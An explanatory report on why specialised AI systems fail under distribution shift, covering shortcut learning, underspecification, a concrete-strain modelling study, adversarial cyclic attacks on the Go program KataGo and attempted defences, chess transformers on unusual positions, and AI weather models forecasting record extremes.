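# The limits of specialised AI systems in unfamiliar situations, in reading context and in handling several tasks

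## What a specialised AI system is and why its test scores can mislead

A specialised AI system is a program trained or tuned for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Some play the board game Go, some forecast the weather, and some flag hospital patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such systems often outperform skilled people on average. They can still fail when a situation is unlike the examples in their training data, when the right answer depends on something outside the data they receive, or when one system has to handle several tasks or goals at once. People who rely on one for a forecast or a diagnosis therefore have reason to ask how well its test scores predict its performance in their case.

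Specialised systems are usually contrasted with general-purpose models, which learn from very broad data and can be used for many tasks without retraining. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The definition in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its guidance, depends on whether a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It also mentions that companies can build the model into other systems. Many specialised products now start with a general-purpose model, which a developer trains further on a narrower set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats general-purpose models as bases whose risks depend on how people adapt and deploy them.

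Specialised and general-purpose systems differ in degree. A medical assistant may be built on a model that can also write poetry, but its developers have tuned and checked it only for medicine. Fine-tuning can erase some of the base model's earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The specialised version is sometimes, but not always, better than the general one at its own job.

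### What training minimises and what a test measures

Training starts from a collection of examples, each an input x (a photograph, say) with its correct answer y ("cow"). The system is a function f with many adjustable numbers inside it. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the correct answer. In the simplest case the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the average loss is then just the error rate. Training adjusts the numbers inside f to bring down the average loss over the n examples:

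(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is only a stand-in. What developers want to be low is the expected risk, the average loss over every case that could come from the same source as the examples:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here P is the training distribution, meaning the situations that produced the training examples and how often each occurs. Nobody can compute R(f) exactly, because nobody has all the cases. Developers set aside a random part of their data before training, then estimate R(f) by testing the finished system on that part. Because the split is random, the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, an assumption that statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe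 a good result on such a test as a kind of contract covering the system's aggregate performance on future data from P.

Both the word "aggregate" and the letter P limit that contract. An average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a system that always fails in a situation that makes up one case in a thousand loses only a tenth of a percentage point. An average can also hide poor results in common situations. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that a fake-news detector averaged 88.65% accuracy on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, with 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science stories. An editor who checks only science stories should expect one error in four, which the average doesn't show.

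### When the cases stop resembling the sample

The limit set by P is harder to detect because no calculation on the original data can reveal it. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a system's training data and those in which it is used. Statisticians write the joint probability of inputs x and answers y in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and classify shifts by which factor has changed.

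In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast of the image are different.

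In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, while each answer still goes with the same sort of input. Influenza causes much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer coughing patients have it in July. A model trained on winter patients will therefore diagnose it too often in summer.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates it with the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. A translation system that picks the right word for one region will pick the wrong one elsewhere. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to. The reason is that P(y|x) is what the system was trained to learn.

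The textbook also describes how easily a shift can arise before a system is deployed. A start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Its test score would have been an accurate estimate of R(f), but only for a P made up of sick older men and healthy young ones, and no clinic's patients are divided that way.

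Developers can correct for a shift only if they assume something about how the new data relate to the old. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change. If only the inputs have shifted, a standard remedy is to give each training example the weight β(x) = p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability of that input in the training data and p(x) is its probability in use. Patients of a type three times as common in the clinic as in the training data then get a weight of three. The remedy fails where q(x) is zero, because the weight becomes infinite and the data contain no examples to reweight. Inputs that are very rare or absent in the training distribution are called out-of-distribution.

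### Shortcuts

A shift does the most damage when the system has learned the wrong rule and the original test could not expose it. Suppose a developer collects photographs of cows, 95% of which show grass, while photographs of other things seldom do. A rule that checks only for grass finds 95% of the cows. It also finds 95% of them in a random test split, which has the same proportions, but it finds none of the cows photographed on a beach with no grass.

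Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of failure its general name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Real image classifiers do fail on cows at the seaside, and some label an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. To show the problem more clearly, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing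 in the data favoured shape, the rule a person would have had in mind.

Training need not push the system past the grass rule, even though the remaining 5% of cows still count as errors. Kumar (2026) offers an explanation in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. The experiment used Waterbirds, a standard image collection in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Kumar argues that the network handles the typical images with one shared rule and fits the exceptions individually, almost as if it memorised them. The training error falls either way. A small fixed disturbance to the image flips the network's answer far more often on the exceptions than on typical images. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and give them more weight in a new round of training. This repaired a good part of the failure, raising accuracy on the worst-served group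 of images from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the developer had labels for the groups from the start.

Larger datasets are of limited help. If most photographs of cows show pasture, a million more will mostly show pasture too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that even more varied data may not be enough when nobody recorded the cause of a shift. General-purpose models can also be misled. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two small open models that handle both images and text were trained further on pictures with misleading cues. Their accuracy improved on kinds of misleading cues absent from that training but declined on ordinary pictures.

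### Equal scores, different systems

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks with the same training can have different faults, so faults such as shortcuts cannot be blamed on the data alone. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems with about the same expected risk on P. These systems get about the same test score, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details of training.

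The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, a transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. Fitting the early weeks more carefully would not help to choose between them, but outside knowledge, such as how long patients actually shed virus, would.

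D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with identical data and settings. Only the random seed differed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and the order of its examples. On the ordinary test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy dropped to 19.7%, a familiar effect of changed inputs. But the standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated one. A larger model with much broader prior training did better on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its copies also varied more on altered images than on the ordinary test. When the contrast was changed, their standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

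The same team repeated the exercise with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave similar, and similarly reliable, probabilities for their diagnoses with every familiar camera, but clearly different ones with the new camera. Only 287 images came from that camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though the team's statistical check found that it was unlikely to be due to chance. A clinic using one of these versions could not have told from its standard test score how it would perform with the new camera.

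Across many benchmarks, models that score higher on familiar data also tend to score higher on unfamiliar data, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. The pattern can reverse, however, within large subsets of the unfamiliar data. If it held everywhere, a buyer could pick the best scorer and expect it to remain the best choice after a shift, even if every score fell. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the new data for groups of images on which the better scorers did worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital source not used in training, the overall correlation between accuracy on the old and new data was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images it was −0.60. In a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras,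 such a subset made up about a quarter of the new images. It included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the easier images outside it included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

Since the method searches for images that break the pattern, it might find some in any dataset. The researchers checked the subsets on models not used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The result also varied widely by dataset. In one collection of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset held only 6% of the new images. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). That claim goes somewhat further than the correlations, which describe a tendency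 across thousands of models; the best model on average need not be the worst on the subset. Still, accuracy on the line seems to be a statement about averages, and a weak basis for trusting a system with a particular kind of patient or picture.

A system's confidence may also fail to show when its answers are unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares how models perform on clean and degraded satellite images. On the degraded images, models with prior training on Earth-observation data were no more accurate than general-purpose image models, and they were more overconfident for every type and severity of damage tested. The specialised training may not be the only cause, because the models also differed in other ways.

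### A controlled case: concrete

Most evidence on distribution shift comes from messy data in which several things change together. In *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time. Their networks predict how concrete deforms on a small scale. Concrete consists of stiff lumps of stone, called aggregate, in softer cement paste. Without such networks, engineers must run a slow physical simulation to find the strain around each lump. The team generated artificial samples by computer, with compact or elongated lumps filling either 20% or 40% of the volume, and computed the correct answers with a conventional solver. The laws of elasticity were the same throughout, so this is nearly pure covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and answer does not.

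They trained four specialised networks, one for each combination of density and shape, and stopped training each one when its average error on its training data reached 1%. (An error of 1% means that predicted local strains were off by 0.01 on average when a unit strain was applied to the whole block.) Each network did about as well on new samples of its own kind. The networks trained at 20% density had errors of between 3.07% and 4.43% on the 40% material, three to four times as large as on their own material. But the networks trained at 40% density had errors below 1.5% on the 20% material.

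The study does not fully explain this asymmetry. One plausible reason is that dense concrete contains sparse patches as well as crowded ones, whereas sparse concrete seldom has many lumps pressed close together, so the dense samples cover more of the local arrangements found in either material. Whatever the cause, the difference between the two densities is the same in both directions, so its size alone did not determine the error, which depended on which density the training data had covered.

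A fifth network, trained on all four kinds of material, had errors of 0.52% to 0.98% on every kind and beat each specialist even on the material that specialist was trained on. It also had four times as many samples and the longest training, 9,984 steps against 3,264 for the quickest specialist, so variety may not be the only reason it did better. Broad training removed the shift by bringing all four materials into the training distribution, and how the network would do at 60% density remains unknown.

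Fourel and colleagues also tried to detect errors without running the slow solver. They measured the distance between the network's internal representations of new samples and of training samples. For each specialist, this distance rose with the error, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99, but each correlation rests on only four groups of samples. The distance also did not account for the asymmetry, which a user would most want to foresee.

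### Context, and what "several tasks" can mean

In the concrete study, the input contained everything needed to work out the answer, but often it does not. Context here means information outside the input that changes the right answer. (In computer vision, the word often refers to an object's surroundings within a picture, such as the grass around the cow.) Formally, the answer depends on the input x and some further fact c, but the system receives only x. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for this by assigning each input a spread of possible answers instead of a single correct one, because hidden factors are common in practice.

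When a customer in an American café asks an ordering system for "a coke", they may mean the brand or, in some regions, any soft drink. If 80% of the customers in the training data meant the brand, the best the system can do from the words alone is to assume the brand and be wrong 20% of the time. In a town where the proportions are reversed, it will be wrong 80% of the time on the same words. This is concept shift for the system, because the same input now usually means something different, but not for a waiter who knows which town it is. Adding a field for the location would help the system, while more recordings of people saying "coke" would not.

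"Multitasking" needs similar care, because people use the word for at least three different demands. The first is learning many tasks, where a single network acquires several skills that may support or damage one another. The second is carrying out several tasks at once, as a driver does when steering while watching a cyclist and listening for a siren. The third is balancing competing goals, where a gain on one goal means a loss on another and somebody has to decide how much of each is enough.

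The concrete networks show all three on a small scale, in an earlier stage of the study when every trial had ten minutes of training. The best network for one kind of material and six outputs had an error of 0.19%. The best error doubled to 0.38% when a network had to learn four kinds of material, and also when it had to produce 36 outputs at once for one kind. The four materials are varieties of one task more than separate tasks, and the broader network in the later comparison overcame the handicap with longer training. Speed and accuracy were competing goals. The most accurate of the basic networks took 5.1 milliseconds per sample, while the fastest one below the researchers' chosen error ceiling of 1% took 0.8 milliseconds but had five times the error. An engineer with a few samples to analyse would probably want the slower network, but one who needs millions of evaluations inside a larger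 simulation might not.

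## Superhuman Go programs that lose to unusual play

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of playing Go that beats one of the strongest programs almost every time but itself loses to human amateurs. Programs had overtaken the best human players in 2016 and 2017, when they beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Go seems an unlikely game for a specialised system to fail at, because the board shows almost everything relevant to choosing the right move, the rules never change, and a program can generate practice games for as long as its developers pay for computing time.

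In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and can place only one stone at a time. The game ends after two passes in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

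### Learning from games against itself

KataGo, first published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the value. The program then looks ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give the usual rule for deciding which move a to explore from position s. The search takes the move with the highest value of

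Q(s,a) + C · P(a|s) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried each move, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Each pass through the tree is a visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

The bonus depends on P, so the search neglects moves that the network underrates. Suppose that C is 1 and the network gives the correct reply a probability of 0.001. After 4,096 visits, the bonus for trying that reply is 0.001 × 64, or 0.064. If the reply's estimated value is also 0.1 lower than the leading move's, the search still won't have tried it. After ten million visits the bonus would be about 3.2, and the search would have tried the reply long before then.

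KataGo learned by self-play, playing both sides of its training games. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network's policy to match the search and its value estimate to predict the winner. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

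In self-play, a position enters the training data only if the same network, playing both colours, reaches it, so the program's own moves determine which of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions it learns from. Errors that both sides share can also go uncorrected. If the network wrongly rates a doomed group as safe, it may never attack that group when playing the other side, so the group survives and the result reinforces the error. Kong and colleagues measured a similar effect in Connect Four, where a perfect solver can check every position. In 117 of 814 self-play positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage, and the network then learned from the wrong result.

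### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network, the attacker, in games against it. They used only the attacker's moves as training data. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network but did not need to see its internal numbers. The attacker started out playing randomly and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

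The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules used in computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test. So they trained another attacker, which found a much deeper fault.

This second attacker gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a chain of stones that joins up with itself in a ring around some of the attacker's stones. Meanwhile, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not rescue the ring as it runs out of liberties, and the attacker eventually captures all of it at once. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

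More search helps KataGo resist the attack, but only slowly. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from the high fifties to the low eighties.

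Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it did not learn to play Go well. Amateurs beat it because it leaves so many weak stones on the board. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and learned the method without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

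Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these programs often replied differently. People who had learned the method adapted better, and they beat both programs and also FineArt and Sai.

Researchers only partly understand why rings are so hard for the network. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a ring and on a position in which one changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. This shows where the network starts to treat rings differently, but not why it misjudges them. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe,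 and that this method fails on larger groups.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding the missing positions to the training data. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and that share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

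Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The defences were the added positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a program built on a different kind of network. The table gives the results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the same research.

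| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
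| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates are lower bounds on each program's weakness, since a better attacker might win more often. The May 2024 network faced a different opponent from its predecessor, so it did not necessarily defend worse. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, and every defender in the table except the vision transformer was well above it. The transformer needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans.

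The gift attack is the only new idea in the table. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. Retaking it would recreate an earlier board position, which a rule called superko forbids, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under superko, and its input marks the moves that the rule prohibits, but the rule seldom decides an ordinary game. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches further.

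In the repeated training, 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had met, usually more than 95% of the time with a moderate search, but a new variation on the ring could still defeat it. The variations look much alike to people, and a novice who understands one can handle the others, but the network seems to have learned them more or less one by one. The researchers could not simply run many more rounds, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

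The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, which might make a ring easier to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it could win two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. The original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. This rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The researchers now suspect self-play, because training only against an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore.

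### Where KataGo stands in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo but won the series two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat the program, but Pelrine and others had done so years earlier. Pelrine gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap and won by exploiting a blind spot, whereas Shin received a two-stone handicap and won by playing good Go.

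Those two stones were worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin opened the second game with the "flying dagger", a long corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the comeback to securing territory and avoiding fights. KataGo would presumably still be the clear favourite in an even game under equal time limits.

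The match therefore provides little evidence about rings. KataGo was still improving as of its May 2026 release notes, and by August the study program KaTrain included KataGo version 1.18.1. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates can't be assumed to hold for today's program. But new attackers beat three successive networks that had practised against rings, and showing that the current network is safe would require testing it with a new attack of the same kind.

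### Hunted weaknesses and ordinary novelty

Wang and colleagues used more than 2,200 GPU-days to train the cyclic attacker against one particular program, KataGo. Weather and medical systems, by contrast, meet storms and patients that nobody has chosen to expose their weak points. Before the attack, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the fault. The attacker's 97% win rate therefore doesn't show how often KataGo fails in normal use, and the fault is unlikely to affect someone who wants an ordinary game analysed.

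This objection limits what the attack proves about everyday reliability, but the fault is still real. The attacker could only place stones and pass, and the positions were legal and easy for people to judge. The search found an existing error that years of strong results had not revealed. Once the method was public, anyone could use it. Where people profit from a system's mistakes, as spammers and fraudsters do, a failure that takes effort to find may not stay rare for long.

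Some weaknesses also appear in conventional play. The flying dagger that Shin used is a standard professional opening, but it is so complicated that earlier Go programs were known to handle it badly. KataGo's training includes hand-made positions to correct this. The vision transformer was trained without them, and it showed the old weakness in its game against the professional Ryan Li, according to the commentary in *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of games from the research.

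A chess experiment used strange positions that no opponent had been trained to produce. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, without any search of its own. They removed about 2.5 million positions from the training data, such as boards with three white queens, which can arise only when pawns reach the far side and become queens. Then they tested the model on the removed positions and on stranger ones.

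The model still followed the rules well in unfamiliar positions. It made legal moves every time in familiar test positions, about 97% of the time with extra pieces on the board, and 90.2% of the time on artificial boards with up to fifteen knights. Its choice of moves got much worse, matching Stockfish's preferred move in 56.3% of familiar positions, 30.5% of those with extra pieces, and 2% of the artificial boards. These figures are not strictly comparable because some positions offer several good moves, but that is unlikely to account for a fall to 2%. On puzzles, where usually only one move is right, the model did almost as well on unfamiliar ones (67.7%) as on familiar ones (70.5%).

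Results from whole games were also mixed. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last even though about 96% of its moves were legal, which shows that making legal moves is weak evidence of playing well. Against opponents on the chess site Lichess, its Chess960 rating was about the same as its standard one. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffle hurts both sides. These results suggest that performance declines gradually, depending on how unusual the position is and what the task demands, whereas a trained attacker can cause near-certain defeat.

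A self-play program can be strong and still fall well short of perfect, even without an attacker or a strange board. Kong and colleagues trained small programs of KataGo's general type on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Solvers can identify the best moves in both games, so the researchers could check each move instead of counting wins.

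The Connect Four program agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves, but all 60 of its test games contained an error, and the first came around the second move on average. In Chomp, the program played correctly in sample games on square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins. On a 10-by-11 board, it found a best move only 47.4% of the time when one was available. The study covers two small games and three training runs per setting, so it does not show how far KataGo is from perfect play.

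Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. In Connect Four the agreement rose only to 84.9%. On the 10-by-11 Chomp board the new program played all 60 test games without a mistake. It chose correctly in 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

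## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

A warming climate keeps producing days hotter than any in the historical record, so AI weather models face unfamiliar conditions without anyone searching for them, whereas researchers went looking for KataGo's weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported that three leading AI models did worse than a conventional forecast on record heat, cold and wind, although they were mostly better on ordinary days. Two replies in October found that newer AI models beat the conventional system on record heat. The two sides tested different models, but much of the conflict comes from their disagreement about how to score a forecast.

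### Two ways to make a forecast

Both kinds of forecast start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points on a three-dimensional grid. Forecasting centres produce this estimate by data assimilation, which corrects a recent short-range forecast with new measurements.

A physics-based model then uses the equations for moving air and heat to calculate how that state changes over a short time step, and repeats the step until it reaches the forecast date. Simpler formulas approximate processes smaller than the grid spacing, such as individual clouds. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid points are about 9 kilometres apart on 137 levels, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen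 and colleagues, 2026).

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write its step as

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is typically six hours and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Each training example pairs a past state with the one that followed it. The examples usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and one fixed version of its physics-based model. For a ten-day forecast, the network runs 40 times, each time on its own last output. It does this 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional model.

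The equations in a physics-based weather model hold at 45°C just as they do at 35°C, regardless of a place's past weather. Such a model can still get a record wrong because of its approximations or a poor starting state, but not because the record is unprecedented. A neural network learns its rule only from past weather, so unprecedented weather is a severe form of distribution shift.

### The case against the AI models

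Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month. A July temperature counted as a heat record if it was higher than every July temperature in that cell from 1979 to 2017, the years most of the AI models were trained on. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. These records are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells and at several times.

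The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. All three are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time instead of a range of possibilities. The researchers measured root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was better at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days.

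In graphs that Zhang and colleagues presented in May, errors in forecasts up to ten days ahead range from about 1 to 4°C for all temperatures and from about 1 to 8°C for heat records. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. In two-day forecasts, for margins of up to 6°C or 6 metres per second, their biases reached roughly 5°C too cool on heat records, 10°C too warm on cold records and 12 metres per second too weak on wind records. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and tended to underestimate heat and wind only slightly.

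Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data for each place. The researchers expected newer probabilistic models, which had learned from the same history, to have a similar problem. One of the researchers, Sebastian Engelke, said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (KIT, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events*, 2026). Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the team, pointed out that the three AI models belonged to an "older generation" (Tandon, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, 2026).

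### Why the best single number is too low on the hottest days

Deterministic AI models usually train on squared error, and this determines what their one number means. Let Y be tomorrow's temperature, which is uncertain even with the best knowledge of today's weather x, and let a be the forecast. Write μ for the average of Y given x, with each possible temperature weighted by its probability. Then Y − a = (Y − μ) + (μ − a). Squaring this and taking the average gives

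E[(Y − a)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (μ − a)²

The cross term disappears because Y − μ averages zero. The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the error is smallest when a = μ. Squared-error training therefore pushes a model towards the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible.

If today's weather leaves a 90% chance of 38°C tomorrow and a 10% chance of 44°C, the conditional mean is 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 44 = 38.6°C. A forecast of 38.6°C has an expected squared error of 3.24, compared with 3.6 for a forecast of 38°C and 32.4 for a forecast of 44°C. It is 0.6°C too high on nine days out of ten and 5.4°C too low on the tenth. These errors average out to zero, so the forecast has no bias.

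Now suppose that the local record is 41°C and that a researcher scores only the days that broke it. Those days all reached 44°C, so the forecast looks 5.4°C too low each time, even though it was the best single number to choose given the true probabilities. A forecaster who announced 44°C every day would get a perfect score on these days but be 6°C too high on all the others. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

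The apparent bias can also grow with the size of the record. If the hot outcome is split into an 8% chance of 43.5°C and a 2% chance of 46°C, the mean stays at 38.6°C. The forecast is still 5.4°C too low on average on days above 41°C, but it is 7.4°C too low on days above 45°C. In *Beyond the record*, one of the October replies, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any fixed state of knowledge, an ideal mean forecast is too low on the days that exceed a threshold, and that raising the threshold widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. The rising bias in the graphs therefore doesn't prove that there is a cap.

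Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the deterministic comparison on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019. The results show that forecasts are not strictly capped at the highest values in the training data. Two days ahead, GraphCast predicted 3,888 heat records, each above anything in its training data for that cell and month, and about three quarters of them occurred in ERA5. HRES predicted 5,489. FuXi predicted 1,096 wind records at two days but only 38 at ten days. Averaging would produce such a decline as the possible outcomes spread apart, but Pangu-Weather's wind records did not decline in this way.

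Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021. This version still did worse than HRES on the records of 2020, even though its fine-tuning data included that year. A lack of similar training examples therefore can't be the whole reason for the worse forecasts, which fits the averaging explanation.

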